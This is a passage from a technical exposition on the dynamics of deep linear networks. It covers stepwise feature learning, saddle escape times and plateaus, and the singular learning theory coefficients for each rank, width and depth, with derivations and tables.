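The competition vanishes if different features use orthogonal hidden directions, and then Saxe and colleagues can solve the equations exactly. Let $a_i=b_i=x_ih_i$, where the $h_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors. All the cross terms are zero, and what remains is $\dot x_i=s_ix_i-x_i^3$. The feature's strength in the network is $w=x_i^2$, so $\dot w=2x_i\dot x_i$, or

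$$\frac{dw}{dt}=2w(s-w).$$

Each feature separately obeys the equation of the two-weight network. Its solution is the logistic curve

$$w(t)=\frac{s}{1+\bigl(s/w(0)-1\bigr)e^{-2st}},$$

which reaches half of its final height at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{w(0)}-1\right).$$

Suppose that a target has four features of strengths 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and that each starts at $w(0)=10^{-6}$.

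| Strength | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13.4 | 16.1 | 18.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 46.6 | 57.6 | 68.6 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 86.2 | 108.2 | 130.2 | 0.00125 |

Each climb is 90% complete before the next reaches 10%, so the loss falls in four steps, each smaller and slower than the one before. The first step removes three quarters of the loss. Starting from $10^{-12}$ instead would lengthen the flat stretch between the first two climbs from about 6 units of time to about 23.

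Orthogonal hidden directions are a special initial condition, but Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also worked reasonably well for small random initial weights. They trained a network with 32 hidden units on 32 input patterns, and the simulated learning curves followed the predicted ones, with some delay caused by competition between features. A network with tanh units gave similar curves on the same task, though they expected this similarity to depend on the problem.

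The steps require at least two layers. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) compares the two-layer network with a linear model in which gradient flow adjusts the entries of $W$ directly. With whitened inputs and a start at zero, the linear model follows $W(t)=(1-e^{-t})M$, so every feature is half learned at $t=0.69$, whatever its strength. In the two-layer network, the speed at which a feature is learned is also proportional to its current strength in the network, so features with larger $s$ gain an exponentially growing lead over those with smaller $s$.

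### How small the other features stay

How close the network comes to the next saddle depends on how far the weaker features have grown by the time the strongest one arrives. Zhang and colleagues answer this for the linear equations near the origin. They draw the initial weights independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. If the largest singular value $s_1$ is unique, then when the weights along the top feature reach order one, the weights along all the others are almost surely of size

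$$\varepsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}.$$

The exponent comes from comparing two rates of exponential growth. Weights that grow at rate $s_1$ take time $\log(1/\varepsilon)/s_1$ to go from $\varepsilon$ to order one. In that time, weights that grow at rate $s_2$ go from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon^{-s_2/s_1}$.

For A and B the ratio $s_2/s_1$ is 2/3. With $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$, the weights of B have size 0.1 when A arrives, and with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ they have size 0.01. If the ratio were 0.9, they would already have size 0.25 even with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, and B would start to noticeably affect the loss before A had settled.

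The same comparison gives the length of the next plateau. The second feature still has to grow from $\varepsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$ to order one at rate $s_2$, which takes

$$\Bigl(\frac1{s_2}-\frac1{s_1}\Bigr)\log\frac1\varepsilon .$$

Adding the time spent at the origin gives a total of $\log(1/\varepsilon)/s_2$, the same as it would be without the first feature. With whitened inputs, the features grow in parallel from the start and appear one after another because their growth rates differ.

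This is also why extra hidden units hardly change the plateaus of a linear network, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. The same matrix $G$ drives all hidden units, so they turn towards the same feature at the same rate. (In some nonlinear networks, units grow at different rates, and adding units shortens the plateaus.) Extra units do raise the initial strength $w(0)$, which is a sum over units, but the learning time depends on $w(0)$ only through its logarithm. Ten times as many units would reduce the first half-learning time in the table from 16.1 to 13.2, and with smaller initial weights the reduction would be a smaller fraction of the learning time. All this assumes that the network has at least as many hidden units as there are features to learn.

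### What is proved and what is conjectured

When the hidden directions start out orthogonal, the whole sequence follows from the logistic formula. Gidel and colleagues prove that if time is measured in units of the logarithm of one over the initial size, then as that size goes to zero, each feature's strength approaches a step function that jumps from zero to its final value at a time proportional to $1/s$. Their proof covers both gradient flow and gradient descent with small enough steps. But setting up such a start requires knowing the target's singular vectors in advance.

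Jacot and colleagues allow ordinary random weights, any number of layers and a general convex cost. They draw Gaussian weights once, multiply them all by a factor $\alpha$, and let $\alpha$ go to zero with the width fixed. Their theorem covers the first move, from the saddle at the origin to the second saddle, and assumes that the largest singular value of the cost's gradient at the zero matrix is unique. The path of the weights, timed from the escape, converges to a path of a network with one hidden unit per layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. For whitened inputs and squared loss, that path leads to the best rank-1 fit. The result holds with probability 1 for up to three layers. With more layers, the proof gives a probability of at least 1/2, because it does not rule out that the other initial weights get stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it.

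They conjecture that the pattern continues. In the limit, the path would be a chain of pieces. The $k$th piece would run from one saddle to the next inside a copy of a network of width $k$, ending at a local minimum of that narrower network. In a simulation with four layers of width 100, training on a partly observed 10×10 matrix of rank 3 showed three plateaus, as the conjecture predicts.

The proof for the first move does not carry over to the later ones, for two reasons. Random initial weights are in a generic position around the origin, but earlier training determines how the weights approach the second saddle, and they might arrive along one of the exceptional directions from which the escape is different. Adding a little random noise near each saddle would remove this difficulty. In networks with three or more layers, the second saddle is also harder to analyze, because the loss there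 curves upwards in some directions and is flat to second order in those that lead out, whereas at the origin all derivatives of the loss below order $L$ vanish.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying the symmetric problem, in which the network's matrix is $UU^\top$. They show that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, gradient flow matches a greedy procedure. The procedure finds a stationary point with a single column in $U$, adds a small second column along the direction in which the loss falls fastest, continues with rank 2, and so on. Jacot and colleagues point out that this proof, too, covers only the first step without further assumptions. For the later steps, it assumes that the weights do not approach the next saddle along a bad direction.

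Two more recent papers prove the full sequence by using squared loss, for which the equations have a closed-form solution. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, cover the symmetric problem from general small initializations, provided that the initial $UU^\top$ is invertible. They also state how small the initialization must be and give a time window for each rank during which the network is within a chosen error of the best fit of that rank.

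*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, from October 2026, covers a network with two separate layers. It assumes whitened inputs, output weights that start at exactly zero, and a first layer whose rows start orthogonal to one another, in random directions and with the same length $\sqrt{2\rho}$. Measure time as $t=\tau\log(1/\rho)$ and let $\rho$ go to zero. With probability 1, the network's matrix then converges to

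$$\sum_{i:\;s_i>1/(2\tau)} s_i\,u_ir_i^\top ,$$

as long as no singular value equals the threshold $1/(2\tau)$ and there are enough hidden units for the features above it. In the three-feature example, A appears at $\tau=1/6$, B at $1/4$ and C at $1/2$. Between these times the limit is a strict saddle, so the full chain of saddles is established for this start. The paper credits earlier work with describing the same mechanism in two-layer networks.

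Neither closed-form result covers independent random weights in both layers, or networks with three or more layers. For those cases, the account of the later moves relies on the conjecture, heuristic arguments like those of Zhang and colleagues, and simulations. Batch noise does not seem to change the order in which features appear. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* finds that they still appear from strongest to weakest.

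### Escape with more layers

With more layers, the network takes much longer to leave the origin. Suppose that each of the $L$ layers carries a feature with the same weight $x$, so that $w=x^L$, and that different features do not interact. Then $\dot x=x^{L-1}(s-x^L)$, which gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=L\,w^{\,2-2/L}(s-w).$$

For $L=2$ this is the earlier equation. For $L\ge3$ the growth of a small weight is slower than exponential, since $\dot x\approx s\,x^{L-1}$, and the escape from an initial weight $x_0$ takes a time of about

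$$\frac{1}{(L-2)\,s\,x_0^{\,L-2}} .$$

With $s=1$ and $x_0=0.001$, two layers take about 7 units of time, three layers about 1,000, and four layers about 500,000. Jacot and colleagues find that the time depends on the initial scale $\alpha$ in the same way for random weights, logarithmically for two layers and as $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ for $L>2$ layers.

Depth also separates the features more sharply. In a three-layer network with two features, $s_2=s_1/2$, and initial weights of 0.01, integrating $\dot x\approx s\,x^2$ shows that the weights of the second feature have only doubled, to 0.02, when the first feature reaches order one. In a two-layer network they would have grown to about 0.1. This agrees with Li and colleagues' proof that, for an initialisation proportional to the identity matrix, greedy low-rank learning depends much less on the size of the initial weights when there are three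 or more layers. Deep networks can therefore learn one rank at a time from initial weights too large to produce a clear sequence in a two-layer network.

The delay depends on how many layers start small. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study networks with smooth activation functions and a single output, in which the first $r$ layers start at scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at scale one. The escape time is bounded for $r=1$, grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$, and grows like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r\ge3$, regardless of the total depth. In the three-weight network, for example, the loss near $a=b=0$, $c=1$ has the same form as with two weights, so the third layer does not add to the delay. Their result also indicates that the scaling found in linear networks extends to networks with smooth activation functions, because these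 functions are nearly linear when their inputs are small.

### When the plateaus appear

The initial weights must be small, and how small depends on the width $n$ of the hidden layers. Jacot and colleagues give each weight the variance $n^{-\gamma}$ and measure the distance from the starting point to the nearest saddle and to the nearest global minimum as $n$ grows. For $\gamma>1$, the distance to a saddle shrinks like $n^{-(\gamma-1)/2}$ while the distance to a minimum stays of order one. For $\gamma<1$, the starting point is close to a minimum and far from every saddle. At $\gamma=1$, both distances are of order one. With 10,000 units per layer, $\gamma=2$ gives weights of typical size 0.0001.

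Below $\gamma=1$, a wide network trains as if gradient flow acted directly on the end-to-end matrix, as in the one-layer model of Gidel and colleagues, and both the plateaus and the preference for low rank disappear. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to complete a 30×30 matrix of rank 1 from 20% of its entries. With $\gamma$ well below 1, the learned matrices had almost full rank and predicted the missing entries no better than a matrix of zeros. With $\gamma$ well above 1, the test error approached zero. The theorem about the first move applies to a fixed width and vanishing weights, so the claim that every $\gamma>1$ gives the same behaviour is a conjecture. In these experiments, the plateaus get longer as the network gets wider only because the variance $n^{-\gamma}$ makes each weight smaller, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the variance fixed when they added units.

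Zhang and colleagues argue that the weights need to start near a low-rank invariant set, but not necessarily near a saddle. In such a set, the hidden units are so redundant that a narrower network would train in the same way. They tested this by starting linear networks from large weights of low rank plus a small perturbation. The loss first dropped exponentially with no initial plateau, then showed the usual plateaus and sudden drops. When the initial rank was high enough for the whole target, there were no plateaus. Small random weights are the most familiar way to start near such a set, because the origin belongs to all of them. Large random weights are almost surely far from every such set. Between these extremes, the plateaus become shorter and less flat as the initial scale rises, although the network still learns approximately from simple to complex.

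The last condition is that the singular values differ. If A and B had the same strength, their weights would grow at the same rate, and the network would go almost directly from rank 0 to rank 2. In the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the exponent then depends on how the shared top value compares with the next smaller one. When they made all the singular values equal, only the first plateau, at the origin, remained. A network with a single input or a single output also has only one plateau, because it can learn only one feature.

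When feature strengths are close but not equal, the initial weights must be extremely small for the network to stay near the best fit of each rank during a separate time window. In the table, each feature is half as strong as the one before. For these strengths, Min and Vidal's theorem guarantees a separate window for each rank, with an error of at most 0.01, if every feature has the same initial strength and that strength is below about $6\times10^{-6}$. With an initial strength of $10^{-6}$, the network is within 0.01 of the best rank-1 fit between times 20.7 and 23.0. If two neighbouring features had a strength ratio of 0.9, with the same top strength and error, the guarantee would need an initial strength below about $10^{-31}$.

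With very many features, some singular values must be close together. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* considers the limit in which the numbers of inputs, outputs and hidden units grow together and the singular values fill a continuous range. The separate jumps then merge, and the network learns features smoothly from strongest to weakest. At time $\tau\log(1/\rho)$, it has learned the features stronger than $1/(2\tau)$ and none of the weaker ones. The loss declines continuously, without plateaus.

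## The learning coefficient of each rank

Singular learning theory assigns a learning coefficient $\lambda$ to each rank that training passes through. The calculation for rank $r$ assumes that the true function is a matrix of rank $r$, so that the weights that compute it are global minima of the loss. The result does not apply to a saddle of rank $r$ on the way to a target of higher rank.

Let the data be $y=Bx$ plus Gaussian noise of unit variance, where $B$ has rank $r$, and let $W$ be the network's end-to-end matrix. The excess loss is

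$$K=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\lVert (W-B)x\rVert^2 .$$

If the input covariance is invertible, $K$ lies between two constant multiples of $\lVert W-B\rVert^2$, and constant factors do not affect the exponent in the volume law. An invertible change of coordinates on the inputs and outputs can turn $B$ into any other matrix of the same rank. The coefficient therefore depends on the layer widths and $r$, but not on the strengths of the features.

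Statisticians call the two-layer version reduced-rank regression and often use it to choose the number of hidden units. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out that this is difficult because the learning coefficient depends on the true rank, which the analyst is trying to find. Here the hidden width stays fixed and only the true rank varies.

*Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (Aoyagi and Watanabe, 2005) gives the coefficient and the multiplicity for every combination of widths and rank in two layers. In 2024, Aoyagi extended the result to any depth. The general formula is complicated, but the coefficient is half the codimension of the fibre, so one can also find it by counting conditions on the weights.

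### Why half the codimension

Suppose a smooth part of the fibre has codimension $c$. The loss rises at most quadratically in the $c$ directions perpendicular to it, so all weights within a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ have excess loss below $\varepsilon$. Their volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{c/2}$, which gives $\lambda\le c/2$. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, quotes this bound from Watanabe for statistical models in general.

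The coefficient can be smaller than the bound if the loss is flatter than quadratic. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives the example of a network that computes $b(ax)^p$ with $p\ge2$. The fibre of the zero function is the same cross as in the two-weight network, with codimension 1, but $\lambda=1/(2p)$. With $p=2$, the loss is proportional to $a^4b^2$ and the coefficient is 1/4 instead of 1/2.

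The bound is exact for linear networks. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved this by calculating the codimension independently and comparing it with Aoyagi's formula, so they call these networks "mildly singular".

### Input, hidden and output width 4

Take a two-layer network in which all three widths are 4, so that it has 32 weights, and let the true function be zero. The fibre consists of all pairs with $W_2W_1=0$. Let $k$ be the rank of $W_1$. A 4×4 matrix of rank $k$ satisfies $(4-k)^2$ independent conditions, since $k$ independent rows and columns determine the remaining $(4-k)^2$ entries. The second layer must then send the $k$-dimensional image of $W_1$ to zero, which takes four conditions per dimension. The codimension is therefore

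$$(4-k)^2+4k,$$

which equals 16, 13, 12, 13 and 16 for $k=0,1,2,3,4$. The largest part of the fibre is the one with the fewest conditions, at $k=2$, so $\lambda=12/2=6$. The cheapest way to output zero is for the first layer to discard two dimensions and the second layer the other two.

If the true matrix has rank $r$, one can choose coordinates in which the $r$ features pass through $r$ hidden directions. The other $4-r$ inputs, hidden directions and outputs form a smaller network that has to output zero. Fixing the end-to-end matrix within its rank stratum takes $r(8-r)$ conditions, the dimension of the stratum. Adding the conditions on the smaller network gives a codimension of

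$$r(8-r)+\min_j\bigl[(4-r-j)^2+(4-r)j\bigr],$$

where $j$ is the rank of the smaller network's first layer. The results are as follows, with multiplicities from Aoyagi's formula. The last column gives the complexity terms of the free energy, $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$, for a million data points from a function of that rank.

| True rank | Conditions within the stratum | Conditions on the smaller network | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Complexity terms |
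|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 94.1 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 7.5 | 1 | 103.6 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 107.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 110.5 |

In classical statistics, every row would have $\lambda=16$, half the number of weights. As the rank increases, the first feature adds 1 to $\lambda$, the next two add 0.5 each, and the last adds nothing.

The multiplicity is 2 at ranks 1 and 3 because two values of $j$ tie for the minimum. At these ranks the fibre has two largest pieces, which meet like the two lines of the cross, and the volume gains a logarithmic factor.

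### The general formula

Aoyagi's formula gives the same values without a search over ranks. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates it, and adds a separate term for networks with biases, which the networks here do not have. Let the widths from input to output be $d_0,\dots,d_L$, and subtract $r$ from each to get the reduced widths. Keep the $\ell+1$ smallest reduced widths, with $\ell\ge1$ as large as possible subject to their sum $S$ being at least $\ell$ times the largest one kept. Let $Q$ be the sum of their squares, and let

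$$a=S-\ell\bigl(\lceil S/\ell\rceil-1\bigr).$$

Then

$$\lambda=\tfrac12\,r(d_0+d_L-r)+\frac{S^2+a(\ell-a)}{4\ell}-\frac Q4,\qquad m=a(\ell-a)+1 .$$

For rank 1 in the example, the reduced widths are 3, 3 and 3, so $\ell=2$, $S=9$, $Q=27$ and $a=1$. This gives $\lambda=3.5+10.25-6.75=7$ and $m=2$, as in the table.

For two layers the formula becomes much simpler if the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input and the output. Let the widths be $d_x$, $H$ and $d_y$, and let $c=d_x+d_y-H-r$. Then

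$$\lambda=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 d_xd_y & \text{if } c\le0,\\[2pt] \tfrac12 d_xd_y-\tfrac18c^2 & \text{if } c>0\text{ is even},\\[2pt] \tfrac12 d_xd_y-\tfrac18(c^2-1) & \text{if } c>0\text{ is odd.}\end{cases}$$

The multiplicity is 2 in the last case and 1 otherwise. When all three widths are 100, for example, $\lambda$ is 3,750 at rank 0, 3,775 at rank 1, and 5,000 at ranks 99 and 100.

Published special cases agree with these calculations. Kurumadani derives $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$ directly for one input, two hidden units, two outputs and rank 1. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) reports $\lambda=6$ for three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and rank 3, alongside a numerical estimate of 6.329. In both cases the rank equals the input width, so these results cover only the first term of the formula. The other terms can be checked against Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, who work out the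 fibre of the zero function when all three widths are 2 or all are 3. The fibre has codimension 3 for width 2 and codimension 7 for width 3, where it has two largest pieces. These results match the smaller networks at ranks 2 and 1 in the table, respectively.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi print Aoyagi's expression for the multiplicity without the final $+1$, which would give the cross a multiplicity of 1. The area calculation for the two-weight network gives 2, as Aoyagi's expression does.

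### The balanced point has the smallest coefficient

The coefficients above are for whole fibres, but the local learning coefficient can vary within a fibre. For example, in the fibre of the zero function in the network of width 4, if $W_1=0$ and $W_2$ is invertible, all nearby weights that give the zero function also have $W_1=0$. This imposes 16 conditions, so the local coefficient is 8. At points where both layers have rank 2 and their product is zero, the local coefficient is 6. The coefficient of a fibre is the smallest of its local coefficients, and balanced points, where every layer has rank $r$, always have this smallest value.

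To see why, take any weights whose product has rank $r$. In suitable coordinates for the inputs, outputs and hidden layers, they have the form

$$W_i=\begin{pmatrix} I_r&0\\0&C_i\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_L\cdots C_1=0 .$$

Multiplying every block $C_i$ by the same number $t>0$ does not change the product, so the weights stay on the fibre. The local coefficient does not change either, because rescaling the coordinates of the layers has the same effect on the weights and changes the loss by at most constant factors. As $t$ goes to zero, the blocks vanish and the weights approach a balanced point. Any ball around this point contains some of the rescaled weights and a small ball around each. The volume of good weights near the balanced point therefore cannot shrink faster than it does near the original weights, so the balanced point's coefficient is no larger.

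Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, state this result for networks whose layers all have the same width. They use it to construct weights with known coefficients in networks of up to about 100 million parameters, and they test numerical estimation methods at those weights. They also state that balanced points have multiplicity above one, but the zero function in the width-4 network is an exception, with $m=1$.

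The balanced point is not the only point that attains the minimum. In the example, every pair of layers with rank 2 and product zero also has a local coefficient of 6, even though the fibre is smooth there. At such a pair, the Jacobian of the map from weights to functions has rank $4\cdot2+4\cdot2-2\cdot2=12$, which equals the codimension of the fibre, and the loss rises quadratically in all 12 directions perpendicular to the fibre. The small coefficient at rank 0 therefore comes from a large smooth piece of the fibre that passes through the origin.

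Only a tiny share of the good weights is close to the origin itself. Scaling all 32 weights by a factor $\rho$ multiplies volumes by $\rho^{32}$ and the loss by $\rho^4$. Since the volume also varies as $\varepsilon^6$, the volume of good weights in a ball of radius $\rho$ around the origin is proportional to

$$\rho^{32}\,(\varepsilon/\rho^4)^6=\rho^8\varepsilon^6 .$$

Halving the radius reduces the volume by a factor of 256. So if the true function is zero, most of the posterior is on weights of ordinary size that cancel each other, not on weights near zero. In the two-weight network, by contrast, the logarithm comes from the crossing at the origin, and the posterior slowly concentrates there as the data set grows.

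### Wide hidden layers remove the dependence on rank

Now increase the hidden width to 8 and leave the input and output at 4. For the zero function, the count becomes

$$(4-k)(8-k)+4k=16+(4-k)^2 .$$

Its minimum is 16, at $k=4$, so $\lambda=8$ at rank 0. The two-layer formula also gives $\lambda=8$ at every other rank, since $c=-r$ is never positive. The multiplicity is 1 at every rank, so the zero function and a matrix of full rank have the same $\lambda$ and the same multiplicity.

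With this many hidden units, splitting the conditions for zero output between the layers no longer reduces their number. On the largest piece of the fibre, the first layer maps all four input dimensions into an eight-dimensional hidden space, and the second layer maps them to zero. If $W_1$ has rank 4, adjusting $W_2$ can produce any change in the 16 entries of the end-to-end matrix, so producing the zero matrix imposes 16 conditions on the weights, as many as producing any other matrix. The balanced point still attains the minimum, but the minimum is now the same for every rank.

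The dependence disappears gradually as the hidden layer widens.

| Hidden width | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

By the two-layer formula, every rank has the same coefficient exactly when $c\le1$ at rank 0, which means

$$H\ge d_x+d_y-1 .$$

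At equality, when the number of hidden units is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs minus one, rank 0 has multiplicity 2 and the other ranks have multiplicity 1. With more hidden units, the multiplicities are all equal too. The two-weight network is the smallest case of equality, since $1=1+1-1$, so its cross and hyperbola have the same coefficient but different multiplicities. A network with a single output reaches equality when its hidden layer is as wide as its input.

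The low-rank saddles remain in a wide network, and the Jacobian still loses rank at them. At the origin its rank is zero for any hidden width. Graziani proves that in a class of polynomial networks this loss of rank always lowers the learning coefficient $\lambda$ if the weights have no inactive or redundant hidden units. The theorem does not apply to a linear network without a bottleneck, because the Jacobian loses rank only where both layers do, and a suitable rotation of the hidden layer then reveals a redundant unit. Even at hidden width 4, the Jacobian has rank 15 instead of 16 at balanced points of rank 3, which adds a logarithmic factor to the volume but leaves $\lambda$ at 8.

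### Depth lowers the coefficient of low ranks

Additional layers of the same width have the opposite effect to additional hidden units. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi turn the count for deeper networks into an optimisation problem that has a simple form when all widths equal $d$. To output zero, the network has to lose all $d$ input dimensions somewhere among its layers. If layer $i$ accounts for a loss of $e_i$ dimensions, the corresponding piece of the fibre has codimension

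$$\tfrac12\Bigl(d^2+\sum_{i=1}^L e_i^2\Bigr),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^L e_i=d .$$

For two layers of width 4, setting $e_1=4-k$ and $e_2=k$ gives the earlier expression $(4-k)^2+4k$. The sum of squares is smallest when the losses are spread as evenly as possible, and more layers allow a more even spread. Once there are at least $d$ layers, $d$ of them can lose one dimension each. The codimension is then $d(d+1)/2$, so the zero function has

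$$\lambda=\frac{d(d+1)}4 .$$

Further layers do not lower it. For higher ranks the same argument applies to the $d-r$ dimensions that the network has to lose. Width 4 gives these coefficients:

| Layers | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 or more | 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |

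With one layer, the weights are the entries of the matrix, so each function's fibre is a single point. Adding layers leaves the full-rank coefficient at 8 but lowers the others, so the gap between rank 0 and rank 4 grows from 0 to 3. For width 100, the rank-0 coefficient falls from 3,750 with two layers to 2,525 with a hundred, compared with 5,000 at full rank.

The multiplicity $m$ of the zero function keeps growing as layers are added, even after $\lambda$ has stopped falling. With $L\ge d$ layers it is $d(L-d)+1$, which is 25 for ten layers of width 4. At a million data points, $\lambda\log n$ is then 69, and the correction $(m-1)\log\log n$ subtracts 63 from it. The volume law also has a constant factor that contains $1/(m-1)!$, which alone adds about 55 to the free energy. Without this factor, there would be almost no penalty for complexity, so the leading terms estimate the free energy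 of such networks poorly until the data set is far larger.

In a two-layer network, the multiplicity always equals the number of largest pieces of the fibre, but in deeper networks it can differ. For example, with four layers of width 4 and a true matrix of rank 2, two of the four layers each lose one of the remaining dimensions. There are six ways to choose those two layers, so the fibre has six largest pieces, but the multiplicity is 5.

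When the hidden layers are wide enough, the learning coefficient depends only on the input and output widths, not on rank or depth. If every hidden layer has at least $d_x+d_y-1$ units, Aoyagi's formula gives $\lambda=d_xd_y/2$ for all ranks.

### Diagonal networks

The dependence on rank also disappears if each feature has its own pair of weights. In a two-layer diagonal network, both weight matrices are diagonal, so output $i$ is $a_ib_ix_i$. With whitened inputs and target strengths $s_i$, the excess loss is a sum of separate two-weight losses,

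$$K=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^d(a_ib_i-s_i)^2 .$$

A feature is active if $s_i\neq0$. As in the two-weight network, every feature has $\lambda=1/2$, with $m=1$ if it is active and $m=2$ if it is not.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi give the rule for adding non-negative losses that depend on different weights: the coefficients add, and so do the powers of the logarithm, $m-1$. If $q$ of the $d$ features are active, the diagonal network therefore has

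$$\lambda=\frac d2,\qquad m=1+(d-q).$$

The learning coefficient is the same for every set of active features, from none to all. With four features it is always 2, and the multiplicity falls from 5 to 1 as features become active. Each additional active feature raises the free energy by only $\log\log n$, about 2.6 at a million data points. In the fully connected network of width 4, going from rank 0 to rank 1 raises it by $\log n-\log\log n$, about 11.2 for the same amount of data.

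The difference comes from the weights that connect different features. In the fully connected network, the first layer can send any two-dimensional subspace of inputs to zero and the second layer can send the rest to zero, so the fibre of the zero function has dimension 20 out of 32. In the diagonal network, an inactive feature requires one of its two weights to be zero, and an active feature requires their product to have the right value. Each feature therefore imposes one condition, whether or not it is active, and the fibre always has dimension $d$ out of $2d$.

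## What the Bayesian posterior does near a saddle

When the target has a rank higher than $r$, the best rank-$r$ fit is a saddle, so the learning coefficients in the rank table do not directly apply to it. Yet the posterior can put most of its weight near such a saddle when data are scarce. To explain why, we need a free energy for each region of weight space and a substitute for the learning coefficient at the saddle.

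### The free energy of a region

The free energy $F_n(U)$ of a region $U$ of weight space is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight, so a region whose free energy is lower by 3 is about 20 times as probable. As the number of data points $n$ grows,

$$F_n(U)=nL_n(w_U)+\lambda_U\log n-(m_U-1)\log\log n+O_p(1),$$

where $w_U$ minimises the expected loss on $U$, and $\lambda_U$ and $m_U$ come from the volume law for weights in $U$ with nearly that loss. The last term stays bounded in probability.

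Chen and colleagues state the formula for compact regions that are defined by analytic inequalities and have a minimiser in their interior. They also assume relative finite variance. This means that all minimisers in the region give the same predictions, and that the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between the best weights and any others is at most a constant times its mean. This assumption holds automatically if the network can compute the true function. For a ball around one minimum, Lau and colleagues also require that the prior is positive there and that no other minimiser in the ball has a smaller coefficient.

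In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) keep sample size separate from training time. They use the learning coefficient to compare solutions on a fixed data set, and treat how training moves between those solutions as a question about the optimiser.

A saddle violates the condition on the interior. In a ball of radius $\rho$ around the origin of the two-weight network, the loss is lowest at the edge, at $a=b=\rho/\sqrt2$, where it is about $s\rho^2/2$ below its value at the origin. With $s=1$, $\rho=0.1$ and 10,000 data points, the factor $e^{-nL}$ in the posterior is about $e^{50}$ times larger there than at the origin. The free energy of the ball therefore mostly reflects the loss near its edge, so it depends on an arbitrary choice of radius.

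### Three substitutes for the missing coefficient

One remedy is to replace the data with data generated by the function that the network computes at the saddle. The same weights are then global minima, and their coefficient is the one in the rank table. This works for every saddle, including one where the network has learned B but not A, and the coefficient depends only on the rank.

Another remedy is to restrict the weights to those whose end-to-end matrix has rank at most $r$. On this set the best rank-$r$ fit is a minimum. The set has zero volume in the full weight space, so we must measure volumes within it. Then only the conditions that fix a matrix within its rank stratum count, and the coefficient for width 4 is $r(8-r)/2$. The saddle with B alone is still a saddle on the restricted set, so this remedy does not work there.

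The third option keeps the data and the weights, and measures the volume where $|L(w)-L(w_0)|\le\varepsilon$, with $w_0$ the saddle. The exponent is then at most 1. Arbitrarily close to the saddle, the loss takes values both above and below $L(w_0)$, so a surface with one dimension fewer than the weight space separates the higher losses from the lower ones. Near a point of this surface where the gradient is nonzero, the allowed weights form a layer with thickness proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the gradient is zero all along the surface, the layer is thicker and the exponent is smaller.

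At the origin of the two-weight network, for example, the condition is approximately $s|ab|\le\varepsilon$. The area of the region that satisfies it is proportional to $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the exponent is 1, whereas the cross has $\lambda=1/2$ when the true function is zero. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) also uses an absolute value in its definition, but only in a neighbourhood where the loss is never below its value at the centre, so the absolute value has no effect.

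For the best fits of each rank in the two-layer network of width 4, with a target of rank 4, the three methods give these coefficients:

| Rank of the saddle | Data from the saddle's function | Weights of at most that rank | Absolute loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 1 |

The last column isn't useful for comparing saddles, because it measures the size of the surface where the loss equals the saddle's loss, and most weights on that surface compute different functions from the one at the saddle.

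The restricted coefficient suits a choice between separate models, such as networks with different numbers of hidden units, each with its own prior. In *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, Watanabe and Amari compare a small network with the model $y=0$, which has no weights. They let the true function approach zero as the number of data points $n$ grows, keeping its Kullback–Leibler divergence from $y=0$ at $c/n$. (This divergence is the average amount by which the true function's log-likelihood exceeds that of $y=0$.) For any constant $c$, the model $y=0$ then has the lower free energy with probability approaching 1, because the network's better fit lowers its free energy by only a bounded amount, while its complexity term adds $\tfrac12\log n$.

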